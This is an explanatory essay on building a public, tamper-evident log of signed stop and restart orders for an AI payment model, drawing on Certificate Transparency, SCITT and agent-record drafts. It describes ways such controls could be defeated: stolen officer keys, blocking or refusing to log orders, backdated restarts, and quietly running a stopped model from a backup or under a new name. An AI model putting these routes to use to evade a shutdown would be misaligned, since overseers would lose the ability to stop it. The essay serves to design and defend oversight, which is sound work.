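A monitor's software could run five checks on every new entry.

1. At least two different keys from the current key set signed the entry.
2. A restart cites an earlier stop that is still open, and its scope lies within what remains of that stop.
3. A key change has enough signatures from the old key set, and nobody uses a new key before its start date.
4. The stated time of signing comes before the witnesses' date, by no more than an agreed number of minutes.
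5. No stop has passed its review date without a further entry.

Suppose entry 4 carried signatures from K1 and K2. Both could be mathematically valid, but the entry would fail the first check because entry 1 had removed K2. A thief with K2 couldn't pass the check by dating the order 1 February, because the check uses the entry's position in the log rather than the stated date. Fernandez's verifier instead uses the time stated in the record, with a tolerance of five minutes, so someone who controlled both a revoked key and the clock could keep using the key for that long.

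The second check works only if Arden draws its scopes from a defined list of clients and systems, because a program can't subtract "most European customers" from "all customers". In Fernandez's format the scope is free text, although he suggests that a company could define a vocabulary for it.

The log could accept any order with at least one valid signature from a current or former officer's key, even if the order fails these checks. The signature requirement would keep out spam, and a failed order may be the best evidence that someone has stolen a key. Monitors would flag the faults, and the enforcement point would still refuse to act on a failed order.

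Gaps in numbering can reveal some missing orders, provided the log doesn't assign the numbers. Emirdag's draft gives each agent's records a running number, which either the company or the log can assign, and treats a gap as a sign that someone has suppressed a record. In Arden's case, an order that the officers sign but never submit leaves a gap if their signing software numbers each order, but not if the log does.

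Even the first method reveals a missing record only once a later one appears. Toraman (2026) makes this point about deleted records in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, another draft format for agent records. If order 12 is the latest and Arden withholds it, nobody notices until order 13 appears. The engineer with the backup never signs anything, so she leaves no gap.

### Changing the keys

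Whoever controls the list of keys controls every later order, so key changes need stricter rules than stops or restarts. The closest well-tested model comes from software updates, where an attacker who steals a signing key can send malicious code to every user. The Update Framework (2026), a specification for securing update systems, keeps the trusted keys in a "root" file. To replace root keys, the publisher signs the new file with both the old and new keys.

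The old keys' signatures show that the people who already held authority agreed to hand it on. The new key's signature shows that someone holds its private half. Without that signature, a typing error in entry 2 could have installed a key that nobody could use.

The root files also carry version numbers, and each version remains available. An enforcement point that had been switched off since January could therefore use the keys in entry 0 to check entry 1, then the keys in entry 1 to check entry 2. If it skipped to the latest list, it would have to trust signatures from keys it had never seen.

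*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposal posted to the framework's mailing list, records a key change in a separate file. The file lists the new keys and the number of signatures needed, and enough of the old keys must sign it. One aim is to make it harder for an attacker to restore keys that the publisher has already replaced. In Arden's log, the order of the entries would serve the same purpose, as long as the enforcement point reads as far as the latest key change.

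Entry 0 has no earlier keys to approve it, so nothing in the log can show that K1, K2 and K3 belonged to Arden's officers rather than to someone who set up the log in their names. Arden has to establish this another way, for example by printing the hash of entry 0 in its client contracts and building it into the enforcement point.

Requiring signatures from the old keys has a weakness when two of the three are enough. Two officers, or a thief with two keys, can sign a change that replaces the third officer's key with one of their own. The Update Framework uses multiple keys and thresholds to limit the damage from a compromised key, but a threshold doesn't help once an attacker has enough keys to meet it.

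Logs of users' encryption keys, such as Valsorda's keyserver, rely more on detection. A messaging service has to let users register a new phone after they lose the old one, so it can't always require a signature from the old key. It publishes the change instead, and a user who finds an unfamiliar key under her name knows something is wrong. Arden can combine the two methods by requiring the old keys' signatures and giving every officer time to see the change before it takes effect.

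In Entry 2, for example, Arden logged the addition of K4 on 3 February, but the enforcement point accepted no order signed with K4 until 10 February. During that week, any officer with a current key could have logged an objection, which would suspend the change until Arden's board had spoken to all the officers in person. This waiting period is a proposal for Arden's case, not part of the update framework's rule. It works only if the enforcement point refuses any key change without proof that it has been in the log for the full seven days. Otherwise, two officers could submit the change to the enforcement point privately before the third found out.

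The removal in entry 1 took effect immediately because an officer had lost the laptop with K2 on it, and a week's wait would have given a thief a week to use the key. Immediate removal also stops a thief from objecting to the replacement. But it also stops an honest officer from objecting with her key when her colleagues want to get rid of her, so she would need to complain to the board or the regulator without it.

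Removing her gives the other two officers little extra power over orders. An order needs signatures from two of the three keys, so those two can already sign any order together or block it by both refusing to sign.

The waiting period left Arden with only two usable keys from 2 to 10 February, and it needed both. If either officer had fallen ill, Arden could not have signed a stop, a restart or another key change. It could reduce this risk by letting one officer stop the model while still requiring two to restart it, or by keeping a fourth key in a safe. Either way, the enforcement point should refuse any key change that would leave fewer keys than required signatures.

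### How an officer finds a signature she didn't make

An officer's software can search the log for every entry signed with her key and compare them with a list of what she signed. If it finds an entry that isn't on her list, someone else has used her key. Nobody else can run this test, because the false signature is mathematically as valid as one she made.

She has to compare the contents of the orders as well as their number. Malicious software on her computer could show her a restart for 20 clients while she signs one for 200. Because she did approve an order that afternoon, only the difference in scope would reveal the fraud. A separate signing device with its own small screen would make her list more reliable.

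This requires the entry to show each officer's signature separately. Some schemes combine the signers' shares into one compact signature for the whole group, which proves that enough members took part but may not reveal which ones. A combined signature might suit the witnesses, but for stop and restart orders it would remove the officers' best way to notice a stolen key. Fernandez's version for several signers keeps each person's signature, and his verifier rejects the record if the same person appears twice.

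Unlike DigiNotar, an Arden officer would have a record of every logged use of her key. But she would not learn of an order that a thief sent straight to the enforcement point, unless the enforcement point required proof of logging.

### Receipts from a general-purpose log

Searches up to 7 October 2026 found no operating public log of AI stop orders. The searches were general, so they could have missed a log that a company runs under another name or only for its regulator. The closest published work is one general standard and several drafts and prototypes for AI agents.

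The standard is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises Certificate Transparency from certificates to signed statements about anything. Its main examples concern software, such as a list of a program's components or the results of a security test.

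An issuer signs a statement that identifies the issuer and the statement's subject. The log checks the signature, applies its own admission rules, adds the statement and returns a receipt. Anyone with the log's public key can check the receipt offline. The log may release a receipt only after it has registered the statement, so a receipt is stronger evidence than the promises of later logging that browsers accept for certificates.

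Two of the architecture's rules would suit Arden well. The log has to register its admission rules and trusted keys as separate entries, so an operator who relaxed the rules to let a bad order in would leave a record of the change. The party that submits a statement also need not be its issuer, as with certificates, so a client could submit a stop order if the log's access rules allowed it.

The format is less convenient for orders with several signers, because each SCITT statement has a single issuer and a single signature. Arden's orders need two signatures. The officers could place both inside a statement that Arden signs. Alternatively, each officer could register the same statement separately, as Birkholz and colleagues allow when several issuers agree. With the second method, any SCITT software can check the officers' signatures, but a reader has to match two entries to find one order.

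According to Toraman, a receipt doesn't prove that a named person approved the exact action before it happened, that the machine receiving the instruction carried it out, or that anything changed in the physical world. He wants software to report these as separate results, each of which can fail while the others hold. For Arden, this means two valid signatures on Thursday's restart don't prove that either officer read it.

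### Who is keeping an eye on whom?

The AGTP Transparency Log, part of a proposed protocol for communication between AI agents, is the design closest to a log of stops and restarts. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft from May, defines five kinds of entry, one each for an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, permanent revocation and retirement. Suspension and reinstatement correspond to a stop and a restart.

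A suspension entry contains the agent's identifier, the time, a reason, and the agent's state before and after. A reinstatement entry has the same fields, with no reference to the suspension it ends and no field for scope. An agent is either active or suspended, so Arden couldn't record that it had restarted the model for half its clients. The company that manages the agent signs each entry, but the required fields don't identify the people who made the decision.

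Hood argues that the design is secure because the audited party can't write its own record. Here that party is the AI agent, which doesn't hold the log's signing key. But the managing company, Arden, both decides on suspensions and runs the log, and the draft forbids anyone else to submit entries. Keeping the key from the agent doesn't prevent Arden from hiding a stop or misusing its power to order one. A client holding a signed stop order couldn't log it.

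Emirdag takes the opposite position on who should run the log. The company that operates the agent signs the records, and an independent custodian keeps them. Under the draft, the guarantees against tampering are void if one organisation does both jobs. By that standard, the default arrangement in Hood's draft offers no protection against tampering by the company. Emirdag also requires the company to log every change of its signing key. The records cover actions such as payments and trades, not stop orders. Access to them is restricted, so this wouldn't be a public log either. The company and the custodian could still falsify the records together.

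Outside witnesses would limit what Arden could do with a log it ran itself, but Hood leaves the rules for witnesses and for key changes to a later version. One step in the draft is also circular, because an agent's identifier is the hash of a document that includes the log's receipt, but the log can't issue the receipt without the identifier. Anyone building the system would have to resolve this first. The draft expires on 27 November 2026 unless Hood renews or replaces it.

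A working prototype shows that the logging itself takes little time. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, software that records an AI agent's actions on its user's own computer in a Merkle tree and can hold risky actions until a person approves them. It typically adds less than 1.3 milliseconds per action. Zhang's threat model excludes attackers with full administrator rights, such as Arden's engineer with the backup. Such attackers could halt the recorder and rebuild the log from scratch.

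### Binding a restart to a named person

Fernandez considers an AI agent that has halted itself because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline. If the drift soon passes, the agent may recover automatically. If the drift persists, the agent isn't allowed to adjust its own baseline to clear the halt, and a person has to decide. Fernandez calls the signed record of that decision an Accountability Proof Block, which has three parts.

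- The evidence block, which the system fills in: a hash of the approved baseline, the measured drift, the time, a unique identifier for the event, a hash of the agent's activity so far and the cause of the halt.
- The decision block, which the person fills in: name, decision, reasons and scope. The decision can be to resume, to refuse, or to set a new baseline.
- The person's signature over both blocks.

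The signature covers both blocks, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different halt or replace the evidence the person was supposed to have considered. This is close to what entry 4 needs, and unlike Hood's format, it ties a restart to the halt it ends. Changes to the list of authorised people also require a signed decision, as Arden's key changes do.

In one test, Fernandez created 200 of these records and attacked each in nine ways, such as changing the drift figure, substituting another person's name and signing with an unregistered key. The verifier caught all 1,800 attempts. In another test, he ran seven scenarios with one to three signers, 1,000 times each. In two of the scenarios, an attacker had one valid key but needed two, and the verifier rejected all 2,000 attempts. These tests are useful checks of the software but provide less evidence about the design, since any correct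 use of digital signatures should produce the same results. Fernandez says that his main security proofs rest on known properties of the signature scheme.

A larger simulation produced 3,812 halts. The agent recovered automatically from 2,012, and a signed record resolved each of the other 1,800. A program made those 1,800 decisions without human involvement, by applying fixed thresholds to the drift score, and signed them all in the name of one registered person. With the default thresholds, it chose "resume" every time. With lower thresholds, it chose to resume 1,037 times, refuse 727 times and set a new baseline 36 times. The simulation therefore shows that every halt can end in a valid record, but it did not test whether people would examine the evidence before signing.

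Fernandez places compromised signers outside the scope of his design. Someone who steals a key can authorise a restart, which will be recorded under the key owner's name. Requiring several signers makes this harder, and a public log would give the owner a chance to discover the theft.

Fernandez's prototype doesn't provide such a log, because it links the records in a chain of hashes computed with a secret key, and whoever holds that key can rewrite the entire chain. He suggests adding a Merkle tree or a link to a public transparency log later.

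### What the EU AI Act requires

Hood presents this kind of log as a response to the law, stating that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic event records "with cryptographically verifiable provenance". The full text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page does not require such provenance. Emirdag also goes further than the text by summarising the article as "tamper-resistant logging".

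Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose records must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention signatures, hashes, protection against tampering or public access.

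A stop order for a safety fault would plausibly count as an event relevant to risk, but an ordinary internal log like DigiNotar's, on a server that the company controls, could satisfy the wording of Article 12. Article 12 might not apply to Arden's model, since software that pays companies' suppliers isn't obviously high-risk under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

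## Should a command wait until it has been logged?

An entry's fields and checks help only if the command reaches the log. Arden's engineers have to decide whether to log it before or after the enforcement point acts on it.

If the enforcement point logs first, it doesn't carry out an order until it has proof that the order is in the log. Nobody can then use the order without leaving a record, but Arden can't act while the log is unavailable. If the enforcement point acts first, the order takes effect at once, but someone has to log it later, and a crash or a dishonest officer could prevent that.

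Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no design avoids this choice. A system that confirms a decision before writing anything to permanent storage can't guarantee that the evidence will survive an immediate crash.

### The web's compromise

Certificate Transparency takes a middle course. Under its first specification, by Laurie, Langley and Kasper, a log that receives a valid certificate must immediately return a signed promise to add it within a set period, called the merge delay. The website sends this promise to each visitor along with the certificate. The browser can check the promise with the log's public key, without contacting the log while the user waits. Checks that the log kept its promise happen later, so that network faults and firewalls don't hold up connections.

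If the operator breaks its promise, the signature proves the fault, but browsers will already have accepted the certificate. Cloudflare wrote in 2025 that logs exceed their merge delay fairly often, for example when they accept entries faster than they can add them. Its own logs had a long outage in November 2023 after their data centre lost all power. A log can also lose entries its operator has promised to include if it crashes before saving them to permanent storage.

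When the promises are inside the certificate, as they usually are, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires them from two different logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days, and from three if it is valid for longer. At least two separate operators must have issued them. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, a forum thread with the text of Apple's 2021 rules, gives the same numbers. According to Mozilla's developer documentation, Firefox has extended its own requirement from desktop to Android, starting with version 145.

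The permitted merge delay depends on the type of log.

| | Older logs | Newer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Longest merge delay that Chrome and Apple allow | 24 hours | 1 minute |
| When the log answers a submission | At once | Once the entry has its place in the log |

Apple publishes both limits in its rules for logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* confirms the one-minute limit, and Cloudflare reports Chrome's 24-hour limit for older logs. Cloudflare's newer log software typically returns an answer in one or two seconds.

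A newer log assigns each entry a position before it responds to a submission, so its merge delay could in principle be zero. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome still allows a minute because a log could assign the position and publish the entry slightly later, and because copies take time to spread. A promise that includes a position therefore doesn't prove that anyone else can read the entry yet.

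Arden should require a receipt showing that a restart order has been logged, rather than accept a promise to log it later, as in the older arrangement. Suppose its model makes 20 payments a minute. If the enforcement point accepted a promise with a 24-hour merge delay, the model could make 28,800 payments before any reader of the log saw the restart order. The second specification, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, already provides for such a receipt, since a log that adds an entry immediately should return the inclusion proof and the tree head with the promise.

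### Why stops and restarts need different rules

On an ordinary day, Arden would lose little by logging a stop first. The log takes a second or two and the witnesses take less than one more, and the faulty model makes about one payment in that time.

If a command has to wait until it is logged, a log outage will delay it. According to Cloudflare, Chrome requires logs to be available 99% of the time, averaged over 90 days, which allows 21.6 hours of downtime. If all of that downtime fell on the Tuesday of Arden's fault, the model would make almost 26,000 more payments while the stop order waited. Anyone who profited from the misdirected payments would also have a reason to attack the log.

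Delaying a restart until it has been logged leaves clients without the service in the meantime. They pay their suppliers late or by hand, but Arden can compensate them for this, whereas money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. A restart also removes a protection, so it is the command that outsiders most need to see before it takes effect.

The enforcement point therefore carries out a stop immediately and logs it afterwards, but carries out a restart only when it has a receipt whose tree head enough witnesses have signed. Key changes follow the same rule as restarts, since the waiting period for new keys already depends on proof of logging. During an outage, Arden therefore can't remove a stolen key, but a thief with enough stolen keys can only stop the model, not restart it.

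The draft *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) applies the log-first half of this rule to AI agents. The user signs a statement of what an agent may do, for how long, and what it must never do, together with a hash of the instructions from the company that runs the agent. The statement must be in an append-only log before the agent's software receives control, and the log's inclusion proof fixes the official time of issue. Like a restart order, the statement gives permission to act, so a delay only leaves the agent idle. The user can also mark a statement as too important to check offline, and the software must then refuse it whenever it can't find out whether someone has revoked it.

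Stops can't have the same safeguard, because enforcement points would obey them even if they weren't logged. Arden would need a separate duty to log them. The web now has a similar duty. DigiCert, a certificate authority, reports that Chrome's rules require authorities to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026, where previously they had to log only those intended for browsers.

### Who submits the stop?

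Suppose a thief has stolen K1 and K3 and sends the enforcement point a stop order. He has no reason to log it, so the officers find the model off and no stop order in the log, and may spend hours looking for a technical fault. If the enforcement point itself logs every stop order it carries out, the order appears with both signatures, and the two officers whose keys were stolen each find a signature they didn't make. To keep the order out of the log, the thief would also have to take over the enforcement point or block its connection to the log.

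The enforcement point should also submit the orders it refuses, since they may point to a stolen key. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar design, in which a program between an AI agent and its tools records every request it permits or denies. Racioppi admits that the company running the program can suppress a record before an outside service timestamps it, a weakness that would also affect stops logged after they are carried out. Mandato is still being built and has no measurements yet.

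Arden could exploit this interval by disconnecting the enforcement point after a stop and telling its clients that the outage was maintenance. But the rules require a restart to cite a logged stop, so Arden would have to log the stop before lifting it through the enforcement point. The concealment would therefore end by the time the service returned, unless Arden brought the model back without any order. The witnesses' dates would also reveal the delay.

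In the meantime, the enforcement point needs its own saved copy of the stop so that it can keep trying to submit the stop after a crash. Beshane measured the overhead of saving such a record with RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. Each receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the software signed the receipt. The test used four parallel workers on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip.

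| Work done before the software answers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and keeps no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Writes a record to memory and signs a receipt | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits until the disk has saved the record, then signs | 16 ms | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk made the software more than a hundred times slower. Much of the 16-millisecond delay was time in a queue, because RuntimeGuard-AI saves records one at a time to keep them in order. With a single worker, the delay was about 4 milliseconds. This would be a serious problem for a service that checks thousands of requests a second, but Arden signs about eight orders a year and its model makes one payment every three seconds. The experiment involved no public log, network or witnesses, so the second or two for logging would add to this delay.

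Beshane's software stops accepting requests if it fails to save a record, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. This is the right behavior for a restart. But if a stop command were handled the same way, a faulty model could keep running because a disk was full. If the write fails, Arden's enforcement point should raise an alarm and still shut the model down.

### When being stopped is the danger

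The case for asymmetry depends on the model being safer off than on. But shutting it down without preparation could kill people if it adjusts the drug pumps of 40 intensive-care patients or balances supply and demand on a power grid.

Defining a stop as a switch to a prepared fallback would solve part of the problem. The stop could still take effect immediately, with the pumps holding the last rate that a nurse approved and the staff taking over from there. But a fallback is safe only for as long as the staff can keep up, and a night shift of three nurses can't watch 40 pumps for the 21.6 hours that a log might be down. In this hospital, a delayed restart could therefore endanger patients as well as interrupt service.

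Whether a command should wait until it has been logged should depend on how much harm another hour in the present condition would do, rather than on whether it is a stop or a restart. Delaying a stop means another hour of the faulty model, while delaying a restart means another hour of the fallback. For Arden, delaying a stop would do much more harm, which justifies making only restarts wait. For the hospital, the two harms may be similar, in which case both orders should take effect at once and the enforcement point should log them afterwards. The hospital would then lose the guarantee that nobody can use an unlogged restart order, and would have to rely on people noticing such an order after its use.

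False stops are a bigger threat to these systems than to Arden. A thief with two keys could black out a city. Logging the stop first wouldn't prevent this, because the log would accept his validly signed order. A grid company could require a third signature or give its control room two minutes to object. Either would also slow a genuine stop, and two minutes may be too long if the model is causing a blackout.

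### Outages, blockades and refusals

On Thursday at nine, Arden's officers sign the restart for clients 1 to 200, but the log returns a "service unavailable" error. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling advise submitters to treat this error as temporary and try again later. Until the log recovers, the 200 clients can't use their repaired model. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, says that Chrome's engineers aim to respond to problems with certificate logs within 24 hours. That response time would be slow for Arden.

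An attacker could produce the same situation by flooding the log's servers with traffic. If he also had two stolen keys, the asymmetric rule would help him, because his stop command would take effect without being logged, while Arden's restart would have to be logged first. A blackmailer could keep the model off for as long as he could block the log. Witnesses could also block the log if enough of them withheld their signatures.

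A log operator can also refuse an entry while online. Apple lets certificate logs refuse expired or revoked certificates, for example, and Chrome expects operators to state such grounds for refusal when they apply to join its list. A refused certificate gets no promise. The operator of Arden's log could use a similar rule as a pretext for blocking a restart or keeping an embarrassing stop out of the record.

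Arden would have trouble proving that the operator refused an order. In the second specification, a refusal is an ordinary error message with a type and a description, but without the log's signature. A regulator couldn't tell an order that the operator refused from one that Arden never sent. The operator could be required to sign each refusal, giving the order's hash and the reason, but a dishonest operator could still not reply. Arden would do better to submit a disputed order through the regulator, who would see what happened.

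### Several logs

Certificate authorities used to depend on a single log operator, because Chrome required at least one promise from a log run by Google. According to a comment in *Security Research*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, failures at a Google log in November 2018 also brought down Let's Encrypt. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the end of this requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Chrome has since required promises from logs run by any two distinct operators.

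The benefit of using several logs depends on how many receipts the enforcement point requires. Suppose each log is down 1% of the time and the outages are unrelated.

| Receipts required | Time in 90 days when a restart is impossible |
|---|---|
| From the only log | 21.6 hours |
| From both of two logs | 43 hours |
| From either of two logs | 13 minutes |
| From any two of three logs | 39 minutes |

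Requiring receipts from both of two logs makes outages worse, because either log can block a restart. Accepting a receipt from either log nearly eliminates outages, but a reader who follows only one log can miss a restart recorded in the other. Requiring receipts from two of three logs is a good compromise. A reader who follows any two of the logs sees every restart, because at least one of them must have issued a receipt, and no single operator can block a restart by refusing to log it.

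Using more than one log adds work and expense. Monitors have to follow two logs, and Arden has to pay three operators. The enforcement point has to combine stops and key changes from all three, which may have recorded them in different orders.

The figures also depend on the outages being unrelated, which they won't be if all three logs run the same faulty software. When Chrome began accepting the newer logs in March 2025, it still required at least one promise from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, said one reason was the risk of several untested logs failing together. By November 2025, three operators had newer logs on Chrome's list, running two different programs between them, and he proposed ending the requirement. Chrome's published policy no longer mentions it.

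### Stored receipts and deadlines

The enforcement point can check a receipt offline, so it should keep each one. If Arden's servers reboot during a log outage, the enforcement point can check Thursday's receipt again and let the model run. This doesn't help with an order the officers signed after the outage began. A stored receipt also can't show whether someone has since logged another stop. Racioppi's program refuses to act when its information about withdrawn permissions is older than a set limit. If Arden set this limit at an hour, a log outage of more than an hour would shut down a healthy model.

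A hospital could go further and log an emergency permission in advance, to use if the log is down when staff need to restart the model. This is the kind of blank order that the citation rule was meant to prevent, and anyone who stole it could lift a stop. The hospital could reduce the risk by restricting the permission to a limited mode of operation and replacing it every month.

The remaining remedy is a deadline. If no log responds within, say, four hours, the enforcement point could accept a restart signed by all three officers and the regulator, and submit it to a log once one is reachable. Someone who wants an unlogged restart then only has to keep the logs unreachable for four hours, which Arden can do by unplugging a cable. After that, the regulator's signature is the only protection that doesn't depend on Arden.

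Chrome has a deadline too, but a more permissive one. It needs a current list of trusted logs, which Google publishes daily. If a copy of the browser has gone 70 days without security updates or a new list, Chrome's policy is to stop requiring promises, so the browser keeps working but accepts certificates that nobody has logged. Google says the time limit ensures that new logs can come into use within a fixed period.

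Arden could do without a deadline for its payment model, because its clients can pay by hand for a day. The hospital might need a ten-minute deadline, and should then treat any log outage that coincides with a restart as a possible attack.

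## Can a restart that nobody logged be detected?

Receipts and deadlines cover only orders that reach an enforcement point. The engineer who starts Arden's model from a backup on Wednesday night sends no order, so Thursday morning's log looks the same whether or not the model ran overnight.

A log can prove what it contains, but not that nothing happened outside it. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, states the same limit for a related problem, how an AI company could prove that its system refuses harmful requests. Under this draft format, which expired in August 2026, the system logs every request before any safety check begins, and later logs exactly one outcome for it. The totals should therefore match:

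requests = refusals + generated outputs + errors

If a log holds 1,000 requests, 50 refusals, 930 outputs and 10 errors, an auditor can see that 10 outcomes are missing. Logging each request before handling it makes it harder for a company to record only the ones it handled well. But a request that bypasses the log adds to neither the request count nor the outcome count, so it leaves no gap between them. Kamimura writes that the records are "not cryptographic proof that no unlogged generation occurred".

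Arden's log doesn't even have totals that ought to match, because a stop can stay in force for months without a restart.

### How an observation contradicts the log

Suppose that at 23:00 on Wednesday client 250 sees the model create a new payment from its account. Tuesday's stop covers this client, and the log contains no restart. Arden's rules let the model run again only after a logged restart, so the client's record and the log together prove a breach, though neither would alone. Without the log, Arden could have two officers sign a restart order on Thursday, backdated to 22:30 on Wednesday, and claim they had approved it then. The log prevents this because Arden can't insert the order before the tree heads that the witnesses signed overnight.

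The proof holds only under four conditions.

- The system that the client saw is the one Arden stopped, and the client is within the stop's scope.
- The client's copy of the log is recent enough. A tree head from 18:00 can't rule out a restart order at 20:00, so the client needs one that the witnesses dated after 23:00.
- The model created the payment after the stop took effect. The bank might have been holding a payment from Tuesday.
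- Someone else can check the client's record. A client in a dispute with Arden could invent a payment, but the bank would have its own record of a real one.

Even then, the contradiction may not prove a restart, because the stop command may never have reached the server that made the payment. To show that the model restarted, someone must have observed that it was off after the stop command and running again later.

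### One stop, three sites

The draft *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, September 2026) explains how to distinguish these possibilities. It covers orders to stop, suspend or restrict AI agents, and separates five facts that a single label such as "stopped" would combine: someone decided to stop the system, someone dispatched the order, an enforcement point received it, the enforcement point applied it, and an observer saw the intended effect. Evidence for one of these facts doesn't establish the next.

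Suppose Arden runs its payment model at three sites, each with its own enforcement point. By 18:00 on Tuesday, two sites have confirmed the stop.

| | Dublin | Frankfurt | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Two officers signed | Same order | Same order |
| Dispatch | Sent 14:10 | Sent 14:10 | Sent 14:10 |
| Receipt | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Application | Applied | Applied | Unknown |
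| Observed effect | Bank received no new payment orders from 15:00 to 18:00 | Unknown | Unknown |

The log entry for the stop proves only that the decision was made. An outside party has observed the stop take effect in Dublin, but in Frankfurt there is only the enforcement point's own report that it applied the order.

Madrid's silence has several possible explanations. The order may have been lost on the way. The enforcement point may have shut the model down but then lost its connection or sent a confirmation with the wrong order number. Or someone in Madrid may have received the order and ignored it. Because the silence doesn't prove that Madrid obeyed or defied the order, Abak requires the result to stay "unconfirmed". A refusal or a rejected transmission would count as a failure only if it was recorded. The result for the whole stop is inconclusive because one of the three confirmations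 is missing.

If Madrid reports on Wednesday morning that it applied the stop at 14:11 on Tuesday, a new report can mark the site as confirmed. Abak recommends keeping the earlier report too, so that readers can see what Arden knew on Tuesday evening. The draft leaves the response to the operator. Arden might, for example, send someone in Madrid to switch off the servers. But the draft forbids treating an unconfirmed safety order as delivered.

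Arden has to set the list of sites before it looks at the replies. Otherwise it could leave Madrid out afterwards and report that every site had confirmed. With a fixed list, it has to account for all three expected deliveries, here two confirmed and one unconfirmed. But a fixed list can still be incomplete. The server that the engineer uses on Wednesday night isn't on it, so three confirmations would prove only that the stop had reached the three listed sites.

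### Payments already on their way

A stopped model can still appear to be running because work it started earlier continues without it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a message before its operator shuts it down. The operator gets confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes the agent's login token and sees its process exit. All three events are real, but a program elsewhere can still pick up the message and act on it.

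Their remedy is to add a block where the action takes effect. In Arden's case, the bank would refuse any order from the model that arrived after the stop. They tested this in 17 scenarios without real outside providers. In three of the runs, the operator only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority centrally, and an action scheduled earlier still went through. In the runs that also had a block at the receiving end, the block rejected the action. The suite is small and the researchers designed it themselves, but it shows why a payment on Wednesday isn't automatically evidence of a restart.

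A block at the bank would also provide better evidence. If the model created and sent a new payment order at 23:00, the bank, which is outside Arden, would have a dated record of it even though no money moved.

### Four cases

Whether anyone can detect an unlogged restart depends on what restarted and where.

| Case | Log alone | Log with an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends an unlogged order to a working enforcement point | Shows a refused order, and the model stays off | Not needed |
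| A copy runs on other servers | Shows nothing | Detects it if the observation reaches the copy |
| The same model runs under a new name | Shows nothing | Detects it only with evidence that the model is the same |
| A restart goes beyond its stated scope | Shows nothing | Detects it if someone outside the scope sees the model working |

If the enforcement point requires a receipt from the log before it carries out a restart order, it refuses an order that has no receipt and logs the refusal. A hospital that lets orders take effect before logging them would have to rely on its staff to notice an unlogged restart.

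The engineer's backup is a copy on other servers, so all three enforcement points can correctly report that the model is off at their sites while the copy runs elsewhere. The bank and the clients can see any payments the copy makes to suppliers, but if Arden uses it only for its own forecasts, it will not appear in the log and nobody outside the company will detect it.

When a system has a new name, the dispute is about which system it is rather than whether it is running. Arden openly offers "Payment Assistant 2" and says it's a different model. Comparing hashes can settle this only if the files are identical. Even then, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that the same files can be installed twice or restored after someone has withdrawn permission to run them. They propose giving every installation its own number and a recorded parent,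 and tying permission to this record instead of to the files. A stop that covers a model would then also cover its descendants, and a restored backup would count as a new installation with no permission of its own.

Under such a rule, a running system with no recorded origin would contradict the register. Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 of their test cases, but it didn't verify who was making each request. The guarantee also depends on the register being complete. If Arden falsely recorded Payment Assistant 2 as an unrelated model, an observer would need other evidence to detect this, such as testimony from the people who built it.

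A restart that exceeds its scope is probably the easiest to detect in a public service. Thursday's order covers clients 1 to 200, so any of the other 200 clients could detect such a restart by comparing the log with its own account. They can do this only because the log entry states the order's scope.

### Signed statements that the model is still off

Arden could make an absence of log entries less ambiguous by requiring regular reports during a stop. Every six hours, each site would sign and log a statement such as "the payment model in Dublin sent no payment orders between 12:00 and 18:00 on 4 March". The closest published design is Abak's record of an observed effect, which identifies the system, observer, method, period and result. A two-day stop at three sites would add 24 of these statements to the log.

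The statements would make a quiet restart harder to excuse because the people responsible could no longer just say nothing. Someone would have to either miss a deadline or sign a false statement, which could serve as evidence later. The statements would also help establish that the model had been off before someone saw it running. If each statement included the hash of the latest tree head, nobody could prepare it before that tree head existed.

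A missed statement might be due only to a network fault, so it should count as unconfirmed, like Madrid's silence. A statement that arrives on time covers only the place and period it names. It can also be wrong, because software might keep signing automatically after the counter it reads has stopped working, and a dishonest Arden could make its own enforcement points sign anything.

An outside signer would be better, but a signer needs more than a separate name or signing key to be independent. Abak requires that neither the party that issues the order nor the one that applies it can control the observer or rewrite its records. The draft cites a test program whose enforcement records didn't meet this standard because the system under control could write to them, so they were labeled corroboration, not proof. A bank or a regulator's device could meet the standard.

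### Testing a public service from outside

A client could run a check without waiting for statements by submitting a test invoice for one euro with a random number in the payment reference. If a payment comes back with the right number, some system processed the invoice after the client sent it. Anyone could do something similar with a public chatbot by asking it a question that includes a random number. Searches found no published trial of this kind of test to check whether a system has stayed stopped, so its reliability is unknown.

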